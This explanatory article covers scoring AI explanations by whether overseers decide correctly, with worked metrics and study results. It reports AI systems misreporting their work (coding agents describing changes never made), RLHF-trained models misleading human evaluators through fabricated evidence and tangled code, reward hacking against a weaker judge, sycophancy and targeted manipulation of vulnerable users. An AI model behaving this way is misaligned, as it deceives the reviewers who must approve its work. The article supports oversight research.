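# Scoring explanations by held-out decision accuracy and adversarial critique

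## Why score an explanation by the decision that follows it?

When a person has to approve an AI system's work, the system usually also supplies an explanation, such as a summary or a justification. To score explanations by decision accuracy, evaluators take a case whose right answer they know, give the explanation to someone who does not know the answer, and record whether that person decides correctly. Whether the person liked the explanation does not affect the score. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise systems whose work they could not easily produce or check themselves.

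An AI coding agent that rewrites part of a project's payment code might open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change, and describe what it changed and why. An engineer then reads the description, looks over the code and approves or rejects the change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents with their descriptions. An automatic similarity score flagged 406 of them (1.7 per cent) as badly at odds with the code. The true figure may be higher, because the score caught only 55 per cent of the mismatches that human annotators found in a hand-labelled sample. Among 432 descriptions that the annotators judged partly or wholly wrong, the most common fault (45.4 per cent) was claiming changes that the agent had never made.

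Reviewers accepted 28.3 per cent of the flagged pull requests and 80.0 per cent of the others, so they evidently weren't misled by many of the bad descriptions. But these rates don't show whether the reviewers decided well. A description can be wrong about sound code or accurate about code with a serious bug, and nobody has established which of these 23,247 changes should have been accepted.

Evaluators therefore use known-answer cases, in which they know the correct decision but the overseer does not. The overseer is whoever must decide after receiving the explanation, here the engineer. In many experiments the overseer is a language model, which researchers call a judge. The explainer is the AI system that produces the explanation. A known-answer case might be a pull request in which the evaluators have planted a bug, or an old one whose bug was discovered a month after the merge. A case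 is held-out if nobody used it to train or select the explainer.

The simplest score is the share of correct decisions. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong or flawed proposals that the overseer approves, is worth measuring separately because a bad merge is usually worse for the engineer than a delayed good one. False acceptances also seem to be more common than false rejections. In most of the judge-debater pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges erred mainly by approving wrong solutions.

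### What ratings pick up

Asking the engineer how clear or trustworthy the description seemed would take far less work than building known-answer cases, but people give good ratings to explanations that don't help them. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people choose the best age for hypothetical retirees to start claiming US Social Security. During ten practice problems, one group read explanations that gave reasons (a long lifespan favours filing later, because the monthly payment rises), another read text that only restated the answer or the instructions, and a third got no explanation. On ten further problems without help, the group given reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the group given restatements and 2.87 for the group given no explanation. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied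 with the AI agent.

Trust can mislead in the same way. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience accepted or rejected nine real pull requests with the help of an AI recommendation. With the recommendation alone, trust averaged 3.41 out of 5 and participants followed the advice 67 per cent of the time. Adding review comments raised these figures to 3.77 and 89 per cent. Also adding detailed explanations tied to particular lines of code raised trust to 3.99, but participants followed the advice only 77 per cent of the time. Every recommendation was correct, so following it meant deciding correctly. A team that chose explanations by the trust questionnaire would have picked the detailed ones, even though review comments alone led to more correct decisions.

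That result needs some caution because the gap between the two explained versions was not statistically significant after correction on either measure. Also, no recommendation was wrong, so the experiment could not test whether the fuller explanations would have helped anyone catch a bad one. They might have, since all the participants who voiced disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or doubt about it, had read the fullest version.

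Confidence and compliance are no more reliable as measures. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but did not change their accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, in which 320 people predicted incomes and school results. Narrative explanations made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

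Explanations sometimes help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed participants hard exam problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61 per cent of the right answers and, judging from the published accuracy figures, about 53 per cent of the wrong ones. With an explanation arguing for the answer, the rates were 75 and about 58 per cent. With an explanation giving the case for and against, they were 68 and about 47 per cent. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable. Still, counting acceptances alone would have ranked the one-sided explanation first, although participants who saw it accepted the most wrong answers.

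### Goodhart's law and the experiment of Wen and colleagues

In all these studies, the ratings were only uninformative, because nobody had trained the explanations to get high ratings. Such training makes the problem worse. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Language models have usually been trained to win human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. They then adjust the original model until its outputs get high scores from the reward model.

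Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain how this can go wrong by separating three quantities. *R\** is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. *R*<sup>human</sup> is the verdict of a person with limited time. *R*<sup>train</sup> is the automatic stand-in for that person, and the only one that training raises directly. At the start the three roughly agree, since correct answers tend to look correct. But training raises *R*<sup>train</sup> by whatever route is easiest, and if it is easier to make wrong answers look right than to make more answers right, *R*<sup>train</sup> goes up and *R\** does not. A rise in the training score without a rise in the quality it stands for is called reward hacking. If the stand-in shares human weaknesses, *R*<sup>human</sup> rises as well, and a human spot check will then confirm the false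 improvement.

Wen and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this with human evaluators. They used two small models of the time, each with about seven billion parameters. One answered reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, a dataset with passages of some 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. They trained it in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and once with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. The other model wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems. It was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

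For QuALITY, the evaluators were 35 experienced readers who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, they were 10 engineering and computer science students who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers checked the verdicts against known answers, called gold labels. The QuALITY labels came from annotators who had no time limit, and the APPS labels came from running the full set of tests.

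| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | False acceptance rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setting, but correctness barely moved. The headline increases in false acceptances, 24.1 per cent on QuALITY and 18.3 per cent on APPS, are in percentage points and cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They came from changes in the outputs, not from reduced effort by the evaluators, who on APPS spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The question-answering model invented or cherry-picked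 evidence more convincingly and stopped contradicting itself when defending wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and its incorrect programs could still pass every test an evaluator thought to try. When Wen and colleagues trained on *R\** instead, correctness improved, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

How much of this came from ordinary training is now in dispute. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code for their 2026 ICLR Blogposts critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the QuALITY reward models never received the story, so they could not reward correct answers as such. The model in training received only the story's first few hundred tokens, which left 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable. When the critics reran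 the general-reward setting with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. With truncated stories, the newer model learned little but did not hack the reward either, so the original effect seems fragile in more than one respect. On APPS, the setup truncated roughly a third of the problem statements, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the result there.

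Wen's team replied in the critique's forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2026), that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the story imitates a person who has no time to check a long text.

The critics did not repeat the human study, and its measurements still hold. People given three minutes did approve more wrong answers from that trained model. But the critique weakens the claim that standard training produces such a model by default. On QuALITY, the model mostly had no way to determine the correct answer, and the reward could not reflect whether its answer was correct, so it could learn little except persuasion. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often training goes wrong, but it fairly shows what happens when the reward carries no information about the truth.

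Other evidence does not depend on that setup. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chat model, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a trial with a small group of users went well, and that the company gave this result more weight than the unease of some expert testers. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The company blames a combination of changes and says the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

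In the simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, models trained on user feedback learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. An average rating would barely reveal this behaviour. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to above 80 per cent, but in a simulated marketplace it also increased the frequency of empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language.

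In the clearest recent case, the overseer is a language model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to write mathematics solutions that a weaker, frozen judge (one that training does not update) would approve. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The reward did not show this decline, and the researchers could detect it only because they had the correct answers, which they kept out of the training.

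### Four designs against gaming

Researchers have tried four designs, each meant to stop a different kind of gaming. Graded decisions tie the explainer's score to whether the overseer decides correctly on cases with known answers, so persuading the overseer to approve a flawed proposal lowers the score. Hiding the test cases from the explainer, or replacing them regularly, prevents it from tailoring explanations to particular cases or memorising their answers. Fresh evaluators are people or models that the explainer was not trained or selected against, and they are meant to expose tricks that work only on one familiar judge. Some tricks work on more than one judge, however. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a model trained against one judge can learn outputs that deceive others too. Rival critics are second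 systems that attack or check the explanation before the overseer decides, as in debate, where explainer and critic argue before a judge. They are meant to catch errors and omissions that an overseer would miss alone.

Most experiments on these designs use worked solutions and arguments as the explanation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a history of debate research that moves mainly from questions about stories to mathematical reasoning, and in the APPS half of the Wen experiment the evaluators saw a program with no explanation at all. In such tasks the explanation is the work under review, or an argument for a single answer. The engineer's case differs because the description and the code are separate, and either can be faulty without the other. Applying these results to descriptions, briefings and rationales is therefore an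 inference that few experiments have tested directly.

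## How is decision accuracy turned into a score?

To score a coding agent's descriptions, evaluators need known-answer pull requests and two comparable groups of engineers. One group sees only the code, and the other sees the code with the agent's description. The evaluators then give each verdict a utility, a number for how good or bad its outcome is. In the simplest scheme a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average utility is just accuracy. Decision uplift is the difference between the two groups:

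uplift = average utility with the explanation − average utility without it

If engineers decide 70 per cent of cases correctly from the code alone and 76 per cent with the description, the uplift is six percentage points. An engineer who has judged a pull request will remember it, so the two verdicts on each case have to come from different engineers. Evaluators randomly assign engineers and cases to the two conditions, so that only chance can give one condition easier cases or better engineers.

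### What to compare the explanation with

An explanation usually comes with a recommendation, and the recommendation alone may account for any rise in accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) separated their effects by comparing participants who decided alone, with an AI prediction, or with the prediction and an explanation of it. The prediction tended to help, but the explanation added no specific benefit.

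A much larger body of experiments shows the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI's help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The gain over people alone averaged 0.62 in the 142 effect sizes where participants saw an explanation and 0.65 in the 228 where they did not.

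The choice between those two baselines can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with an AI's help, while the AI alone reached 73 per cent. The help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the pair still did 4 points worse than the AI alone. For oversight, the person alone is usually the right baseline, because the aim is to avoid leaving the decision to the system whose work is under review.

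The meta-analysis leaves open the possibility that explanations sometimes help, because it compares experiments that differ in many other ways and its search ended before most of the research on explanations written by language models. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its 95 per cent interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies had varied the feedback experimentally.

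If that pattern is real, a single test session without feedback will underestimate how useful an explanation is to an engineer who works with the same agent for months and learns when to believe it. But once feedback has shown an overseer the answer to a case, evaluators can't use that case to test the same overseer again.

### Class balance and the cost of errors

Plain accuracy counts every error equally, so it can hide serious harm. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 proposals, of which 70 are sound and 30 are flawed. Without explanations, the overseer accepts 60 of the sound proposals and 15 of the flawed ones. After reading a persuasive explanation for each, the overseer accepts all 70 sound proposals and 25 of the flawed ones. Accuracy is 75 per cent both times, because ten more correct acceptances offset ten more wrong ones. The table adds two fixed rules for comparison.

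| Measure | Unaided | With explanation | Accept everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 83% | 100% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 68% | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss if a false acceptance costs 5 and a false rejection 1 | 85 | 125 | 150 | 70 |

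Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound proposals that the overseer accepts and the share of flawed ones that the overseer rejects. Without the explanation, the overseer accepts 60 of the 70 sound proposals and rejects 15 of the 30 flawed ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent. With the explanation, the overseer accepts all 70 sound proposals but rejects only 5 of the flawed ones, which gives 58 per cent. Any rule that ignores the proposals gets exactly 50 per cent, however many of them are sound.

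Plain accuracy lacks that property. Accepting everything gives 70 per cent accuracy here and would give 95 per cent if 95 of the proposals were sound. This matters during training because the share of sound work changes as the explainer improves. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the model's share of correct answers rose from slightly under two-thirds to a peak of nearly three-quarters, so a judge that approved everything would have appeared to improve too.

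Macro-F1 handles class balance differently, by taking the unweighted average of the F1 scores for flawed and sound proposals. For flawed proposals, precision is the share of rejected proposals that were flawed, and recall is the share of flawed proposals that the overseer rejected. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Unaided, precision is 15/25 and recall is 15/30, so F1 is 0.55. With the explanation, precision is perfect, but recall drops to 5/30 and F1 to 0.29. For sound proposals, F1 is 0.83 unaided and 0.85 with the explanation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses macro-F1 because a judge who hears only one side tends to agree with it, and accuracy can reward a judge for defaulting to one verdict.

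The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the verdicts track the truth, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance:

(correct acceptances × correct rejections − false acceptances × false rejections) ÷ √(accepted × rejected × sound × flawed)

For the unaided overseer, the coefficient is (60 × 15 − 15 × 10) ÷ √(75 × 25 × 70 × 30), or 0.38. Kenton and colleagues chose it because it uses all four counts and can show when a judge has become too lenient or too harsh. They treat a fall in the coefficient during training as their sign of reward hacking. In the worked example, however, it falls only to 0.35, because the overseer now rejects just five proposals but is right about all five.

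Neither measure weights errors by how harmful they are, so evaluators have to choose the weights separately. If accepting a flawed proposal is five times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the unaided overseer's loss is 15 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 85, and the explanation raises it to 25 × 5 = 125. Even the unaided overseer then does worse than a rule that rejects everything, which has a loss of only 70. A team that followed that rule would never merge anything, so a weight of 1 per rejection is probably too low when every change is affected, but the example shows that the ranking depends heavily on the weights. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the two errors also differ in model training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

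Explanations can also make an overseer reject too many correct answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that were either correct or violated one of the user's criteria. They varied how much checking was claimed in the accompanying explanation, from no explanation to a step-by-step account of the checks. In the main comparison, more elaborate explanations lowered accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent. The judges caught practically all the errors throughout, but the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39 to 60 per cent.

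Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these possibilities. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell flawed work from sound work, and the criterion is how suspicious the overseer must be to reject the work. In this experiment, sensitivity stayed about the same, but the criterion moved towards rejection. Chen and colleagues calculated that for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed explanation prevented 7 missed errors and caused 105 more false rejections. It was therefore worthwhile only if a missed error was at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false rejection.

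The review that exposed each error was always plainly visible, so the experiment cannot show whether elaborate explanations help to hide errors that are harder to find. The effect also varied by model. Results for two Claude Opus models barely changed, while the share of correct recommendations that a Qwen model rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent.

### Scoring confidence as well as verdicts

A verdict alone does not record how confident the overseer was. An engineer who approves a faulty change with 55 per cent confidence may ask a colleague to check it, but one who is 95 per cent confident probably won't. Evaluators can instead ask for the probability that the proposal is sound and score that probability with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score only if they report what they believe.

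The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the reported probability and the truth (1 for sound, 0 for flawed), where lower is better. Someone who thinks a proposal is 70 per cent likely to be sound and reports *q* expects a score of 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*². This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.21. Exaggerating to *q* = 1 raises the expected score to 0.30. If the proposal is flawed, a report of 0.95 scores 0.90 and a report of 0.55 scores 0.30.

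The restaurant experiment shows a difference between models that accuracy does not capture. The Qwen model reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. A Gemma model reported 75.6 and 91.3. A reviewer could use the Gemma model's lower confidence to decide which verdicts to double-check, but the Qwen model's confidence would be almost no help.

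Proper scoring rules can also account for some errors being worse than others. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that every utility function has an equivalent proper scoring rule. Evaluators take the reported probability, work out the best verdict for someone with that belief, and score that verdict. If a false acceptance is five times as bad as a false rejection, accepting is worthwhile only when the probability that the proposal is sound is above five-sixths. Evaluators who cannot agree on how much worse one error is than the other can repeat the calculation for a range of thresholds and report the worst result.

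### How much could an explanation help?

An uplift of two points is disappointing if twenty were available and impressive if only three were. To estimate what is available, Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how the available information relates to the right answer and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. With information *V*, this reasoner achieves the rational benchmark:

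*R*(*V*) = E<sub>*v*</sub>[ max<sub>*a*</sub> E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *v* ) ]

Here *s* is the true state (sound or flawed), *a* is the verdict, *u* is the utility, and *v* is what the reasoner sees in a particular case. The inner part of the formula picks the best verdict given *v*, and the outer part averages over all cases. A reasoner with no information about individual cases can only choose the best fixed rule, such as accepting everything, and achieves *R*(∅).

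The framework defines three values of an explanation:

- The theoretic value is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), where *X* is everything there is to see in the case. It is the most that anyone could gain by telling cases apart.
- The human-complementary value is *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*), where *A* stands for the verdicts that people give without the explanation. It measures how much useful information those verdicts leave unused.
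- The behavioural value is the average utility of real people with the explanation minus their average utility without it, which is the same thing as decision uplift.

The 100 proposals can illustrate all three if we assume that a perfect reading of the code would settle every case. The figures are reductions in loss per 100 proposals.

| Value | Both errors cost 1 | False acceptance costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
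| Theoretic | 30 | 70 |
| Human-complementary | 25 | 70 |
| Behavioural | 0 | −40 |

With equal costs, the best fixed rule is to accept everything, which loses 30. Using the unaided overseer's verdicts reduces the loss to 25. With a cost of 5, the verdicts don't help an ideal reasoner, because only 80 per cent of the proposals the overseer accepted are sound. That is below the 83 per cent threshold for accepting, so the reasoner would reject every proposal whatever the verdict. A good explanation could have improved the decisions a lot, but the persuasive one made them worse.

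The theoretic value depends on the decision and the available information but not on any particular explanation. This follows from a proposition that may seem surprising at first. If an explanation *Z* is computed from the case's features *X* and the AI's answer *Ŷ*, an ideal reasoner who already has *X* and *Ŷ* gains nothing from it:

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the true state, the derived signal cannot be worth more than the original. Anyone with *X* and *Ŷ* could compute *Z*, so adding *Z* cannot raise the benchmark. It cannot lower the benchmark either, because *Z* can be ignored. The benchmark is therefore the same with or without *Z*.

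So when such an explanation helps people, it is because they are not ideal reasoners. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limitation. Some people extract only a noisy version of the information in front of them, and an explanation can make that information easier to use. Others form the right beliefs but choose poorly among the possible actions. An engineer with twenty minutes to review 2,000 lines of changed code belongs to the first group.

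The proposition holds only if the overseer has all the information the AI used to compute the explanation. If a coding agent runs a test and truthfully reports the result, the engineer gets information that is not in the code she was shown, and even an ideal reasoner could benefit from it. Evaluators should therefore record what the overseer could see, because an explanation may improve decision accuracy either by adding new facts or by making facts the overseer could already see easier to use.

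The framework also separates what an explanation reveals by itself, *R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅), from what the reader must still find in the case. A large *R*(*Z*) does not always indicate a good explanation, because it can result from leakage, where the explanation gives away the scored answer without conveying the knowledge behind it.

Guo and colleagues offer their framework as a way to diagnose disappointing results like those in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They cite the meta-analysis as covering 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes. They tried the framework on two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were poor at this without help, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to 1 points. The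 explanations in that experiment held almost no useful information beyond what people's own verdicts contained, so a small pilot without explanations could have predicted the failure.

In the hotel experiment, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that the explanation's content was responsible. Evaluators can check this by giving another group a dummy explanation of similar length and appearance.

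The rational benchmark is also hard to compute for text or code. Every pull request is different, so a naive calculation treats each one as a unique signal that perfectly identifies its own answer. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that the result holds on held-out data. The benchmark then depends on the grouping, and it may miss a single unusual line that makes a change dangerous.

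### Does the score reward telling the truth?

Decision uplift measures how well overseers decide with the explanations they currently get, but not whether the explainer would do better by misleading them. That matters once training rewards the explainer for winning approval. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) illustrate this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The judge's accuracy under OpenTrust would therefore be above 90 per cent, even though the judge would believe a lie just as readily.

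Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares what an AI earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for a false one:

agent score difference = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>

Evaluators run the protocol twice on each question. In one run they instruct the AI to argue for the true answer, and *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge then gives that answer. In the other run they instruct it to argue for the false answer, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives that answer. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. The difference between their natural logarithms, ln *p*<sub>true</sub> − ln *p*<sub>false</sub>, measures the AI's incentive to tell the truth. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so the AI does better by arguing for the true answer. Under OpenTrust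 both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the AI has no incentive to tell the truth.

The same idea applies to the 100 proposals if the explainer earns a reward for each acceptance. The unaided overseer approves 86 per cent of sound work and 50 per cent of flawed work, a gap of 36 points. With the persuasive explanation, the overseer approves 100 per cent of sound work and 83 per cent of flawed work, and the gap shrinks to 17 points. This gap always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so balanced accuracy also roughly measures how much the explainer gains from doing sound rather than flawed work.

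A zero probability would make the logarithm infinite, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on the Brier score. Their small experiment used 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The difference was 1.24 when the judge heard no argument. In consultancy, one system argues to the judge and no critic replies. The judge could also ask questions in this setup, and the difference fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. Questioning the AI apparently made the judge easier to mislead. Debate did somewhat better than no argument, with a difference of about 1.4.

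The measure assumes that a model told to argue for a false answer behaves like one that has learned to deceive. But a model may well learn tricks in training that an instruction does not bring out, in which case the measured incentive for honesty will be too high. The published figures are also averages, whereas a single convincing description of a dangerous change may be enough to cause serious damage.

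### How many human decisions does a score need?

All these measures need enough decisions to distinguish a real change from luck. Suppose evaluators want to know whether an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the test's power) and a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The standard approximation for the number of decisions in each group is:

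*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The two groups together make 2,500 decisions, which take about 208 hours at five minutes each.

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. Detecting a rise from 70 to 71 per cent would take about 32,600 decisions per group, or more than 5,400 hours in total. Measuring the false acceptance rate also takes many decisions, because only flawed proposals count towards it. Detecting a change from 50 to 55 per cent takes about 1,560 flawed proposals per group. If 30 per cent of proposals are flawed, that means 5,200 proposals per group and nearly 870 hours in total. Evaluators can save time by planting more flawed proposals, but overseers may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work.

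The formula also assumes that every decision is independent. In practice, one engineer judges many cases and many engineers judge the same case, so more decisions are usually needed than the formula suggests. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgments, but these covered only 19 tasks, and they accounted for this when calculating their uncertainty.

Checking every training update this way would take too long. At 208 hours each, 1,000 updates would take 208,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person. Measuring the unaided group only once would roughly halve that. Training can use noisier scores, because errors in individual rewards partly average out over many updates. But even with only one five-minute verdict on each of 256 explanations, an update would still take 21 hours, and 1,000 updates would take over 21,000. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts per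 solution, which is practical only because their judge was a language model.

For these reasons, developers would normally use a model to produce the scores during training and people for occasional checks. Ten checks of 208 hours each would take one person about a year. Each check would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, but only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a two-point change.

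## Can an explanation raise the score without conveying knowledge?

An explanation can make an overseer more accurate just by giving away the answer. Suppose a coding agent starts the description of every sound change with "This" and of every flawed one with "The". Engineers who learn the right answer after each decision will soon notice the pattern, and can then judge every change correctly without opening the code. Decision uplift will be large, although the engineers understand the code no better. This is leakage, and it can happen without a hidden signal, since a bare "safe to merge" has the same effect on an engineer who believes it.

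Evaluators can expose leakage by testing the same explanations in two ways. In an assisted test, the overseer reads each case's explanation before deciding the case. In a transfer test, the overseer studies some cases with their explanations, then decides new cases without explanations. The table gives invented accuracy figures for three groups of engineers, who all study 40 past changes and their results before judging new ones.

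| Descriptions of the 40 past changes | New changes, with descriptions of the same kind | New changes, without descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| The opening word encodes the answer | 100% | 70% |
| The text explains why a repeated payment request can charge a customer twice | 85% | 80% |

The coded descriptions easily get the highest score on the assisted test, but the engineers learn nothing from them that they can use later. The engineers who read about double charges can look for the same fault in the next change.

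An engineer who approves an agent's changes normally has the description available, so the assisted test is closer to that job. A transfer test would be too strict, because a remark that line 212 drops the currency code may expose a serious bug and still be useless for every other change. Leakage is a problem here because the engineer's accuracy then comes entirely from the agent. If the agent is mistaken, or has learned that approvals are rewarded, an engineer who relies on the description's opening word will approve the flawed changes too.

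The transfer test more closely resembles the overseers' job when they later have to act without the agent's help. For example, an engineer may have to repair the payment system during an outage, or decide which kinds of change the agent can merge without review.

### Taking the explanation away

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, built a transfer test for automated use. They illustrate it with university admissions. An applicant who wants to predict a committee's decisions can study past applications and their outcomes. The committee's reasons for each outcome should make the predictions better, but a stock phrase about having received too many applications will not. The committee is the teacher, the applicant is the student, and the value of the explanations is:

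value = agreement with the teacher after studying with explanations − agreement after studying without them

Both agreements are measured on new cases with no explanations attached. The formula resembles decision uplift, except that the student has to predict what the teacher decided, whether or not the teacher was right. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well someone can predict a model's outputs. This is a different goal from deciding correctly, because an engineer who can predict that the agent will call a change safe still has to find out whether the change is safe.

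In the main experiment, the teacher was a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and was right 93.5 per cent of the time. Each explanation highlighted a tenth of the words in a review. Pruthi and colleagues also made deliberately empty explanations, which highlighted the first tenth of the words if the teacher's answer was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. Anyone who saw these highlights during the test could tell each of the teacher's answers from their position.

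The students were other language models. After training on 2,000 reviews without explanations, one of them agreed with the teacher on 92.6 per cent of new reviews. Adding highlights of the words the teacher had weighted most raised this to 95.2 per cent, while adding the empty highlights lowered it to 88.3 per cent. The empty highlights did help a simpler student network, raising its agreement from 71.1 to 77.4 per cent after training on 4,000 reviews. But random highlights raised it to 75.8 per cent, so most of that gain probably came from the extra training exercise rather than the encoded answers.

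An explanation can raise the score without conveying knowledge even if the student doesn't see explanations during testing. For example, an explanation that listed all the teacher's internal parameters would let a student copy the teacher perfectly, but no person could learn anything from it. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues allowed only formats that people can read and used several kinds of student.

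The experiment with human students was less successful. Thirty crowdworkers, divided into three groups, each studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's answers on 20 reviews without them. The group that had studied random highlights predicted 75 per cent of the answers correctly, and the two groups that had studied highlights from real methods predicted 68 and 69 per cent. None of the differences was statistically significant. Forty examples may be too few for a person to work out how a classifier behaves. In the Social Security experiment, explanations with reasons did improve people's later unaided choices, but a rule about when to claim is much easier to learn than the behaviour of a neural network.

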